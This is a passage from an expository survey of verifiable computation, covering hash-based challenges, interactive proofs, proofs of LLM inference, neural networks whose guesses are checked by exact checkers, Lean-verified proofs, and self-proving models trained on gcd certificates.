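Fiat and Shamir's 1986 remedy is for the prover to compute the challenge itself with a cryptographic hash function. The function turns any data into a short string of digits that looks random and nobody can predict without running the function. The prover hashes the input together with its commitment and uses the output as the challenge. Changing the commitment changes the challenge, so the prover can't fit one to the other. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the response.

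The hash must cover the input matrix A too. If it covered only the words "A is non-singular", the prover would know b before choosing A and could pick a singular matrix for which Aw = b has a solution.

Removing the interaction weakens the guarantee. The error bounds for the interactive version hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the hashed version is sound only if nobody can find a weakness in the hash function, which no one has proved. A dishonest prover can also try false commitments in private until one produces a challenge it can pass. An error probability of 1 in 1,000 is therefore useless, and designers aim for something closer to 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

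All of the certificates above are for particular problems. General protocols, which Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, explains step by step, apply to any computation that can be laid out as a suitable network of additions and multiplications. For the product of two 2,048×2,048 matrices, Dumas compares a general protocol with Freivalds' check:

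| | General protocol | Freivalds' check |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's time | 18.23 s | 0.65 s |
| Of which certificate | 0.13 s | 0.00 s |
| Checker's time | 2.89 s | 0.01 s |

With the general protocol, checking took more than four times as long as the faster prover needed to multiply the matrices. The gap between the provers came mostly from a slower multiplication, since the slower prover spent only 0.13 of its 18.23 seconds on the certificate. Freivalds' check lets the prover use the fastest multiplication program available.

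### Long exponentiations in the search for primes

Volunteers searching for record-size primes use their computers to test a candidate m by computing a^(m−1) modulo m for some number a between 1 and m. Any result other than 1 proves that m isn't prime. The calculation is mainly millions of successive squarings, and one hardware fault makes every later step wrong. Volunteer projects such as PrimeGrid used to check each result by having two machines run the test.

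In *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme*, Li and Gallot (2022) replaced the second run with a short proof. To illustrate the main idea, suppose the prover claims that starting from 3 and squaring four times modulo 101 gives 16. The successive values are 9, 81, 97 and 16. The prover reveals the middle value, 81, which splits the claim into two smaller ones, that two squarings lead from 3 to 81 and that two squarings lead from 81 to 16.

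The checker picks a random number Q and uses it to merge the two claims into one, that two squarings lead from 3^Q·81 to 81^Q·16. For Q = 2, these numbers are 22 and 37 modulo 101, and squaring 22 twice gives 80 and then 37, as required. Each round halves the number of squarings left to check, so ten rounds reduce a million squarings to about a thousand. In practice, Q comes from a hash.

An earlier version of this scheme worked only when the calculation consisted entirely of squarings. Li and Gallot extended it to all exponents, including those that require multiplying by the base *a* between some squarings. PrimeGrid adopted the method, and its throughput doubled immediately.

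The soundness proof assumes that the prover can't find a number other than 1 that gives 1 modulo m when raised to a fairly small power. An obvious exception is −1, whose square is 1. A prover that reverses the signs of both the middle value and the final result will pass whenever Q is odd. But a hardware fault is very unlikely to produce exactly this pattern.

### Interactive certificates for logic solvers

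Interactive methods can also replace some of the huge proofs that logic solvers produce. They turn a formula into a polynomial. For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which is 1 if x or y is 1 and 0 if both are 0. Adding up its values over all four combinations of x and y gives the number of solutions, 3.

The sum-check protocol lets a prover demonstrate such a total without the checker going through all the combinations:

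1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and leaves x open, which gives x + 1. The checker confirms that x + 1 adds up to 3 over x = 0 and x = 1.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5, for which x + 1 is 6. The prover now has to show that the values at x = 5 add up to 6, and sends the polynomial 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, as required.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and evaluates the original polynomial itself. Both 5 + 7 − 35 and 5 − 28 are −23, so it accepts.

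A prover that falsely claimed 4 solutions would have to send a different first polynomial, such as 2x + 1. This agrees with the correct polynomial, x + 1, only at x = 0, so almost any random x would leave the prover with another false claim to defend. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values, but the check needs only 100 rounds. Real protocols calculate modulo a large prime.

Complexity theorists have known since around 1990 that such protocols exist for a very wide class of problems, but the provers were too slow to be practical because they went through every combination. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) found that one type of solver already performs most of the computation the prover needs. These solvers store logical functions as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that can also represent the prover's polynomials.

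The solver blic handles formulas with "for all" and "there exists". On the largest version of a domino game, it took 25 seconds to find and certify the answer. It exchanged 132 megabytes with the checker, which took one second, and the probability of error was below one in a billion. An older certifying solver took 81 minutes and wrote a proof of more than 7 gigabytes, which took another 86 minutes to check. The older solver and its checker were written in Python, a slow language, so the method accounts for only part of the difference.

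In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) apply the approach to model checking, which determines whether a design has a stated property in all its possible behaviours. When the prover was limited to 15 minutes, the checker never needed more than 3.6 seconds. But the system was on average almost six times slower than a standard model checker.

Most solvers for ordinary Boolean formulas don't use decision diagrams. For these solvers' proofs, *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checker that questions two provers separately. The provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver. The checker can't detect whether the provers are communicating with each other, so the method protects against bugs but not fraud.

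### Correct results and faithful executions

Freivalds' check depends only on A, B and C, so it can detect a wrong C whether the cause is a bad algorithm, a programming mistake, a faulty chip or fraud. A general protocol instead shows that a particular program produces a given output from a given input. Dumas calls the first kind of check a proof "of a result, not of a computation", and points out that only this kind can detect bugs in the program.

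A proof of execution attached to Mathematica's determinants would have confirmed only that the code returns −3.26·10^9768. Such a proof, like the complete log that McConnell and colleagues rejected as a certificate, rules out hardware faults and tampering but not bugs.

The two kinds of proof coincide when the program is simple enough to serve as the specification. For example, a program that multiplies matrices row by column is the definition of the product. iSMC lies between the two kinds. Its checker confirms that each recorded operation on decision diagrams had the stated result, which catches bugs in the code for those operations. That check alone wouldn't show whether the solver had carried out the right operations.

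### Proofs that a neural network produced an output

People who use a language model over the internet can't see which model answers them. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a provider could save money by secretly using a smaller one. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that customers can't verify the numerical precision, hidden instructions or amount of reasoning either.

A proof of execution can settle such questions. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and proves, with each answer, that a model with those weights produces this output from this prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the weights can remain secret.

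*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover of this kind that is not zero-knowledge. Language models normally calculate with rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of additions, so the same prompt can produce different text. Sable therefore uses a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers. It proves every token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply, the random choices between tokens, and where the reply ends, so the provider can't cut an answer short.

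Sable calculates modulo a fixed 31-bit prime. Because this prime is known in advance, a prover could otherwise hide an error that is a multiple of it, as in the determinant check. The proof includes limits on the size of every intermediate number, which rule out such an error.

For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The whole-number version's most likely next token matches the original model's only 86.3% of the time. After about 19,000 proofs, a customer could reconstruct all the weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

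FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. It proves about 111 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion weights, 16 billion of which are used for each token. By default, though, each proof checks only one output token, and the system handles 1,024 tokens at a time. Song aims to prove replies from commercial services without changing how they run their models. A proof for a model with 600 million weights took 450 seconds, and the argument that this version reveals nothing is still incomplete.

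Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. It also proposes a much lighter check, which commits to the whole computation in 6 milliseconds but opens only the values along a path through the network. Proofs remain slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a time of almost nine minutes for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019.

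None of these proofs shows that an answer is true. The network that learned to predict gcds gets 252 and 198 wrong, and a proof of inference would establish that the network had produced this wrong answer. Such proofs are useful when the identity of the model matters, for example to an auditor who has tested one model and wants to know whether customers are getting the same one.

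## Neural networks that propose answers to an exact checker

The simplest way to get certified answers from a neural network is to generate and check. For example, a network that proposes a gcd of 252 and 198 must also supply multipliers for a checker to test. A wrong answer has no valid certificate, so the checker rejects it and the network tries again. If the checker is sound, the network's error rate does not affect whether an accepted answer is correct, only how long the search takes and how many problems get solved.

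The average time per answer is easy to estimate if each guess is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The search always makes a first guess, and with probability 1 − p that guess is wrong and the search starts over. The expected number of guesses E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)·E, which gives E = 1/p. If a guess takes g seconds and a check takes c seconds, an answer takes (g + c)/p seconds on average. A network that is right one time in ten, with 2 seconds per guess and 1 second per check, needs an average of 30 seconds per answer, which is worthwhile if the alternative takes an hour.

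Repeated guesses from one network are not independent. Suppose a network has a 40% chance per guess on half of all problems and no chance on the rest. Its first guess is right 20% of the time, so if guesses were independent, it would need five per problem on average. Instead, it averages two and a half guesses on the problems it can solve and never solves the others. The user has to stop at some point, but stopping doesn't prove that a problem has no correct answer, because there may be one that the network never produces.

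### Integrals

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) treated integration as a translation problem. They wrote each formula as a sequence of symbols with every operator before its operands, so 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes "+ 2 × 3 + 5 2". A transformer then learned to turn the sequence for a function into the sequence for its antiderivative.

Training used tens of millions of functions paired with their antiderivatives. One way to get such pairs is to integrate random functions with a computer algebra system, but this is slow and yields only integrals that the system can already do. Lample and Charton's main alternative was backward generation, which starts from the answer. The program generates a random function, such as x·sin x, and differentiates it, which is fast and always works. The derivative, sin x + x·cos x, becomes the problem, and the original function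 becomes the solution.

Backward generation rarely produces simple problems with long answers. The antiderivative of x³·sin x, for example, has 15 operators, and a random generator is very unlikely to produce it. Lample and Charton therefore added a third method, based on integration by parts. If the program already has −cos x as an antiderivative of sin x, it can subtract this from the product x·sin x to get x·sin x + cos x, an antiderivative of x·cos x.

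To check a guess, they differentiated it with SymPy and compared the result with the original function. (SymPy is a large library, so this check relies on much more code than the gcd checker does.) For each problem the network produced up to 50 candidates, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed. The success rates depended heavily on how the training and test problems were made:

| Training data | Solved, problems integrated by software | Solved, problems generated backward |
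|---|---|---|
| Integrated by software | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Generated backward | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% |

A network trained only on backward data learned that integration makes formulas shorter, which is usually true of such data but not of integrals in general. It failed on functions as simple as x⁵·sin x.

This also affects the paper's best-known result, a comparison with commercial software. On 500 problems the network solved 99.6%, Mathematica 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. All 500 came from the backward generator, so they were the kind of problem that the network had trained on. Even so, it solved some problems that Mathematica could not, such as the integral of

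(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The answer is arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). It is easy to check because the polynomial under the root is 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)². Mathematica could find the integral once someone had rewritten the root in this form.

Lample and Charton also trained networks on differential equations, and the candidate answers were far from independent. On second-order equations, the network's first candidate was right 43.0% of the time. At least one of ten candidates was right 73.0% of the time, and at least one of 50 was right 81.2% of the time. Ten independent candidates, each with a 43.0% chance of being right, would include a correct answer 99.6% of the time.

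*A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020) repeats a criticism by Davis that this model is "like the worst possible student in a calculus class", with plenty of practice and no understanding. The criticism may be fair, but a sound checker would still reject any wrong antiderivative the network proposed. The lack of understanding instead reduces coverage, as in the drop to 27.5%. The network also can't recognise when no elementary antiderivative exists. For e^(−x²), which has none, the checker would reject all 50 candidates, just as it would if the network had missed an answer that exists.

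### Functions that prove stability

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) applied the same approach to finding Lyapunov functions, a problem that, unlike integration, has no known general method of solution. These functions are used to prove stability. Two quantities x and y that change over time at rates x′ and y′ have an equilibrium at x = y = 0 if both rates are zero there. The equilibrium is stable if the quantities stay close to it whenever they start close enough. Lyapunov proved in 1892 that this is guaranteed if there is a function V, now called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as x and y change.

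Backward generation again starts from the answer. Take V = x² + y², which changes at the rate 2x·x′ + 2y·y′. The simplest system in which V never increases is x′ = −2x, y′ = −2y, where the quantities move in the direction that reduces V fastest. A network could recover V from this system by integration, so it would be poor training data. The generator therefore disguises the system in two steps:

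1. It multiplies each rate by a random function that is never negative. Multiplying the first by x² gives x′ = −2x³.
2. It adds a motion that leaves V unchanged. Adding xy to x′ and −x² to y′ has this property, because 2x·xy − 2y·x² = 0.

The resulting system is

x′ = −2x³ + xy
y′ = −2y − x².

Here V changes at the rate −4x⁴ − 4y², which is never positive. V is no longer obvious from the equations, but anyone who has V can confirm this rate by substitution.

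For polynomial systems, Alfarano and colleagues checked the network's guesses by looking for sums of squares, such as (2x²)² + (2y)² in this example. For other systems, they used a numerical test and a solver for logical formulas with real numbers, which guarantees the conditions only within a chosen distance of the equilibrium. They also tested the checkers on functions that were correct by construction. With a ten-minute limit, the sum-of-squares checker timed out on 10.4% of these functions and the logical solver on 17.4%. Neither checker classified a correct function as incorrect. Because they counted every timeout as a failure, their reported success rates for the network may be too low.

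The network for polynomial systems solved at least 99% of new problems from the backward generator, but only 73% of systems that existing software had solved. Its success rate fell further, to 35%, on a related task in which V may also be zero away from the equilibrium. Adding 300 examples of that task to a million training examples raised the success rate to 89% on that task and to 83% on the systems that existing software had solved.

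The hardest test used random systems, filtered to remove those that were obviously unstable. The best network found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of the polynomial systems with two or three equations, compared with 1.1% for a standard sum-of-squares method and 4.3% for the best earlier neural method. On non-polynomial systems, where no algorithm is known, another network from the same study succeeded on 12.7%. Nobody knows how many of the remaining systems are stable, so these percentages don't show whether the networks missed most of the Lyapunov functions that exist or very few.

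### Sums of squares

The networks for integrals and Lyapunov functions write out a complete answer. A network can also make a single choice inside an existing algorithm, which then does the rest. Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, use one to speed up the search for sums of squares. Their example is

4x⁴ + 12x²y² + 9y⁴ + 1 = (2x² + 3y²)² + 1.

The usual method first lists the terms that could appear inside the squares, here 1, x, y, xy, x² and y². It then uses numerical optimisation to look for a 6×6 matrix of coefficients. Only 1, x² and y² are needed, so a 3×3 matrix is enough. In a larger problem with 6 variables and degree 20, the full list has 26,334 terms, but the answer may need only about 60.

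The network reads the polynomial and proposes a short list of terms. Its training data also came from backward generation, which chooses a short list and a matrix that guarantees a sum of squares, then multiplies everything out. Every term of the polynomial must be the product of two terms on the list, so the program checks for this and adds whatever is missing. If the optimisation still fails, the program lengthens the list and tries again. It decides what to add first by running the network several times with the variables in a different order and counting how often each term appears.

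In the worst case, the list grows until it contains every term that a standard geometric argument allows. A failure with this full list shows that the polynomial is not a sum of squares, which rejected guesses alone can't show. If the list grows by a fixed factor each time, even a bad network adds little time, because the earlier attempts together take at most a constant multiple of the time for the last one.

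The network's own lists were complete for 85–95% of polynomials with a clear structure. On dense polynomials, where most products of listed terms occur, the lists were often incomplete, and they were always incomplete in the hardest cases. The repaired lists were still short enough to save much time. For dense polynomials in 6 variables of degree 20, the average time fell from 1,630 seconds to 18. On the smallest problems, the method was slightly slower than the standard one. Pelleriti and colleagues had no large collection of real problems to test on, so they generated all of these polynomials themselves.

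The prover still has to turn the optimiser's rounded numbers into exact fractions, because even a tiny error can matter: (x − 1)² is never negative, but x² − 2x + 0.9999999 is negative at x = 1. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality*, show what the conversion involves on a large problem, though without a neural network. They prove that

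(x₀ − x₁)/(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/(x₂ + x₃) + … + (x₁₀ − x₀)/(x₀ + x₁)

is never negative when all eleven numbers are positive. They rounded the optimiser's output to fractions and then adjusted the fractions until every coefficient matched exactly. In one of the two certificates, no adjustment exceeded two units in the fourteenth decimal place. The checks in Lean compare more than 40,000 coefficients and confirm that 606 matrices have the required property. For these large calculations Lean runs compiled code, so the result depends on more than the kernel.

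### Gröbner and border bases

A transformer can also try to predict a whole Gröbner basis, as in *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023). Kera, Pelleriti and colleagues object in *Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025) that verifying the prediction takes a full Gröbner basis computation, which removes any gain in speed. Verification is this hard because the network supplies no certificate with the basis. The checker has to apply Buchberger's criterion and also confirm that each predicted polynomial is a combination of the original ones. Without the multipliers in that combination, the second check generally requires solving the original problem. A network that also wrote the multipliers would avoid this, but they can be far longer than the basis.

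Kera and colleagues instead use a network inside the algorithm for border bases, which are relatives of Gröbner bases for equations with finitely many solutions. In each round, the algorithm multiplies every polynomial found so far by every variable and tests whether the products add anything new. Most don't. In a small example with two starting polynomials, only two of the twelve products the algorithm tries are necessary. The network picks out the promising products, so the algorithm tests fewer. After a fixed number of these rounds, the algorithm goes back to trying every product, so it always finishes with a correct basis.

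For systems with five variables and coefficients modulo 31, the network reduced the average time from 7.6 seconds to 2.6. A better linear algebra routine reduced it to 0.9 seconds without the network and 0.6 seconds with it, so conventional programming accounted for most of the improvement. After training on systems of degree 2, the network also sped up computation on harder systems of degree 8, by as much as 1.8 times.

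The network can't make the answer wrong. But unlike a certificate, this guarantee requires the user to trust the program that runs the border basis algorithm, as with any computer algebra system. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026) concerns another such choice, the order of terms. Changing the order changes the basis and the time needed to compute it, but every order gives a valid Gröbner basis.

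### Matrix multiplication schemes

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Let the first matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Two of Strassen's seven products are a·(f − h) and (a + b)·h. Their sum is

af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh,

which is the top right entry of the answer. The other entries are also sums and differences of the seven products.

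Such a scheme is its own certificate. For product number t, let uₜ(i) be the coefficient of entry i of the first matrix, vₜ(j) that of entry j of the second, and wₜ(k) the coefficient with which the product contributes to entry k of the answer. The scheme is correct exactly when, for all i, j and k,

u₁(i)·v₁(j)·w₁(k) + u₂(i)·v₂(j)·w₂(k) + … = T(i,j,k),

where T(i,j,k) is 1 if entry k of the true answer contains the product of entries i and j, and 0 otherwise. The table of numbers T is called a tensor, so this is a tensor identity. For 4×4 matrices it has 16·16·16 = 4,096 cases, which a computer can check in well under a second. The check covers all matrices at once, including ones whose entries are themselves matrices. This allows a program to apply a small scheme repeatedly to multiply large matrices.

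Strassen's scheme applied twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7·7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022 AlphaTensor, a neural network system from Google DeepMind, found a scheme with 47, but it works only modulo 2. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to decide which changes to keep. Other researchers soon found schemes with 48 multiplications that avoid complex numbers. Anyone can verify these schemes from their coefficients alone, without examining the language models or the search.

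Going from 49 to 48 multiplications reduces the number needed for n×n matrices from about n^2.807 to about n^2.792. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4. The company had shown in October that ω is at most 9/4. An explicit scheme can prove an upper bound of this kind, but the lower bound is a claim about every possible scheme, so it needs a mathematical proof.

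### Proofs in Lean

When a language model writes a proof in Lean, the kernel is the checker. This suits generate and check particularly well because the kernel can also check parts of a proof. Suppose that a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If the model can only submit whole proofs, it succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. If Lean checks each step before the model goes on to the next, two guesses per step are enough on average, or 20 in all. (This assumes that the model already has a correct plan for the ten steps, which is often the hardest part.)

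In 2026 AI systems used Lean to settle well-known open problems. One was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for 18 years. It concerns polynomials in n variables that are each 0 or 1, where the value of the polynomial always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial when that variable flips. For example, in

f = 0.1 + 0.5·x₄ + 0.2·x₁x₂ + 0.1·x₃,

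flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect otherwise, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture says that some variable always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d its degree. The number of variables doesn't matter.

Aaronson and Ambainis wanted this result because of what it implies about quantum computers. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining one, and so on until the polynomial is nearly constant. If the conjecture is true, this takes few readings for most inputs, so quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with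 exponentially fewer readings than ordinary computers.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof himself, but believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case that August, wrote an exposition. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

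The kernel checked that a formal version of the statement about polynomials follows, step by step, from Lean's axioms. It can't check whether that version matches what Aaronson and Ambainis meant, so people have to check that by reading it. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. Older proofs by Aaronson, Ambainis and others link the statement to quantum computers.

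A kernel doesn't check what people say about a theorem, either. Aaronson complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the result had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy". The result rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured to be impossible. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers, which relies on a repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have.

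Formal proofs can be too long for anyone to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to study only the statement and the definitions it uses. Both matter for the class groups that PARI/GP computes, because "generalised Riemann hypothesis" can refer to different families of functions. If the theorem covers the functions that Bach's limit depends on, those class groups no longer rest on an unproved hypothesis.

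## Training a model to prove its own answers

The networks that guess antiderivatives and Lyapunov functions only have to output an answer, because a checker can test it directly. A gcd also needs a certificate, which an ordinary network doesn't supply. Amit and colleagues developed a theory of self-proving models, which are networks trained to produce both an answer and its certificate. They released it in 2024 and published it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).

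A self-proving model reads an input x and writes an answer y. The checker can then send queries, and the model replies before the checker accepts or rejects y. For the gcd, no queries are needed. The model sends the answer 18 with the multipliers (4, −5), and the checker verifies the answer by arithmetic. People write the checker and prove that it is sound, and training never changes it.

### Verifiability and correctness

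A model's verifiability, written β, is the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer to a random input. It depends on which inputs are likely, so any reported value of β must come with the distribution of inputs.

High verifiability implies high correctness. Whenever the checker accepts, the answer is either correct or a wrong one that got through, so

β ≤ Pr(y is correct) + Pr(y is wrong and the checker accepts).

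The soundness error s is the highest probability with which the checker accepts a wrong answer. If the checker accepts the model's answers with probability β, the model is correct with probability at least β − s. For example, if β is 96% and s is 1%, at least 95% of the answers are correct. One can measure β by running the checker on sample inputs, without knowing any of the correct answers.

A model can be correct on every input and still have a verifiability of zero, if it never writes a valid certificate. The completeness guarantee doesn't cover a prover that makes occasional mistakes, as any trained network will.

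The probability that an accepted answer is wrong can be higher than the soundness error s. Suppose s is 1% and a model gets every answer wrong. The checker may accept one answer in a hundred, and all of those will be wrong. In general, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is at most s/β, where β is the model's verifiability. With s at 1% and β at 60%, that is about 1.7%. Users can reduce this risk by repeating the check with new random choices. For the gcd, s is zero, so every accepted answer is correct.

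Amit and colleagues extend the definition to approximate answers. For example, there are 168 primes up to 1,000, and a user might be satisfied with any answer within 5 of that. The checker must then accept 168 from an honest prover and reject 180 with high probability, but it may accept or reject 170. With this change, β − s is a lower bound on the probability that the answer is close enough.

### Worst-case and average-case guarantees

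Soundness is a worst-case guarantee that covers every input, while verifiability is an average over the stated distribution of inputs. If users' questions come from a different distribution, verifiability may fall sharply, but soundness doesn't change. A model trained on numbers up to 10,000 might fail to prove its answers for almost all gcds of seven-digit numbers, but the checker would still reject every wrong answer. A user whose answer is rejected can ask the model again or look for a better model.

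Developers can test averages such as accuracy or verifiability, but their customers may not want to rely on the developers' own reports. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can confirm such an average without repeating all the work. In the simplest version, the auditor chooses the test inputs, the developer reports the result for each, and the auditor repeats a random sample of the tests. To raise the average by one percentage point, the developer must misreport at least 1% of the results. An auditor who repeats 300 tests then has about a 95% chance of finding a false result.

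In general, to confirm an average to within g, the developer evaluates on the order of 1/g² outputs and the auditor on the order of 1/g. For g = 1%, that is 10,000 outputs for the developer and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors. The saving is most useful when a person has to judge each output. The auditor still confirms only the average, not the result for any particular output.

### Learning from accepted transcripts

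Amit and colleagues give two training methods. The simpler one, transcript learning, starts with transcripts that the checker has accepted. Each contains an input, a correct answer, and any questions and replies. For the gcd, the extended version of Euclid's algorithm can generate as many transcripts as needed.

The model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens gives the probability that the model would write its whole part of the transcript. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase this product, which leaves out the checker's questions because the model doesn't have to write them.

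This method maximises the model's agreement with the transcripts, which is a lower bound on its verifiability. The two differ because a correct answer can have many valid certificates. For 252 and 198, the multipliers (−7, 9) also work, since −7·252 + 9·198 = 18. A model that writes them has proved its answer but doesn't match a transcript containing (4, −5).

Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning succeeds under certain assumptions. The number of transcripts their proof requires grows with the square of C/ε, where C is the number of tokens in the prover's messages and ε is the acceptable failure rate. Doubling the length of the certificates therefore quadruples the number needed, which is a reason to prefer short certificates. The proof also assumes that agreement is a concave function of the weights, so that training can't get stuck at a poor solution. They acknowledge that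 this is generally false for neural networks.

For some problems, no fast program can produce certificates, but researchers can generate the problems backward, as Lample and Charton did with integrals. The paper's example comes from cryptography, where some methods need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally too hard. It is much easier to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime, choosing new factors if it isn't. For example, the factors 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 210, and 211 is prime.

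### Learning from the checker's verdicts

The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no transcripts. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random input and let the model write an answer.
2. Run the checker and let the model reply to any questions.
3. If the checker accepts, adjust the weights to make everything the model wrote more likely. Otherwise, leave the weights unchanged.

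On average, these adjustments point in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. The model can learn any certificate the checker accepts, including (−7, 9), and doesn't have to imitate a particular prover.

The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. In the gcd experiment, each round used 2,048 inputs. A model with a verifiability of 48% gets about 980 acceptances per round. If its verifiability were one in a million, it would get one acceptance in about 490 rounds, and at zero it would never learn. The checker gives only a yes or no at the end, so a certificate with one wrong digit gets the same reward as random text. Amit and colleagues therefore recommend using transcript learning until the model has a reasonable success rate, then switching to reinforcement learning.

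### Writing out the steps of Euclid's algorithm

The shortest certificate is not necessarily the easiest one to learn. To write (4, −5) straight after the answer, the model must work out both numbers without writing any intermediate results. Amit and colleagues therefore also trained models on annotated transcripts, which include steps of the calculation. For 252 and 198, the steps are:

| Remainder | Multiplier of 252 | Quotient |
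|---|---|---|
| 252 | 1 | 1 |
| 198 | 0 | 3 |
| 54 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 | −3 | 2 |

Each quotient is the number of times the next remainder fits into the current one. Each new multiplier equals the multiplier two rows above it minus the product of that row's quotient and the multiplier one row above. The rows for 54 and 36 give 1 − 1·(−3) = 4, which is the first half of the certificate.

The model writes the gcd, then the steps, then the multipliers. A simple program removes the steps before the checker sees the certificate, so mistakes in them can't affect soundness. To keep the text short, the annotations include only the first T steps, for a fixed T.

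### The gcd experiment

Amit and colleagues tested these methods on a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it from scratch on pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000, chosen so that numbers with one, two, three and four digits were about equally common. They then tested it on 1,000 pairs not seen in training.

| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
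|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reinforcement learning run started from a weaker model than the one with 60.3% verifiability. (The paper gives the weaker model's verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another.) The run took four million rounds and more than a month on a single graphics processor. Annotated training gave a much better result in 100,000 rounds, or about 75 minutes. These results clearly favor training on the steps of a solution when a program can write them out.

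The model trained on plain transcripts gave the correct gcd for 98.8% of pairs but proved only 60.3%. For another 38.5%, its answer was correct but its multipliers were wrong. The checker rejected 39.7% of its answers, and about 97% of those were correct. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that this model's answer is wrong. For the model trained with annotations, the checker rejected only 4.0% of answers, and about a third of those were wrong.

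The gap shows that predicting a gcd and proving it are different tasks. Many pairs have the same gcd but need different multipliers. For example, 252 and 198 have gcd 18 with multipliers (4, −5), while 252 and 234 have the same gcd with multipliers (1, −1), and the first multipliers don't work for the second pair. A model may also be able to use shortcuts to predict the gcd. The experiment used base 210, or 2·3·5·7, so a number's last digit shows whether it is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. No similar shortcut is known for the multipliers.

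The annotated models must have learned to do some of the work of finding a gcd without writing it down. If they had only learned to copy out Euclid's algorithm, a model trained with at most T steps could prove only the gcds that the algorithm finds within T steps. Amit and colleagues estimated how many pairs this would cover, and for every T they tried, the model proved more.

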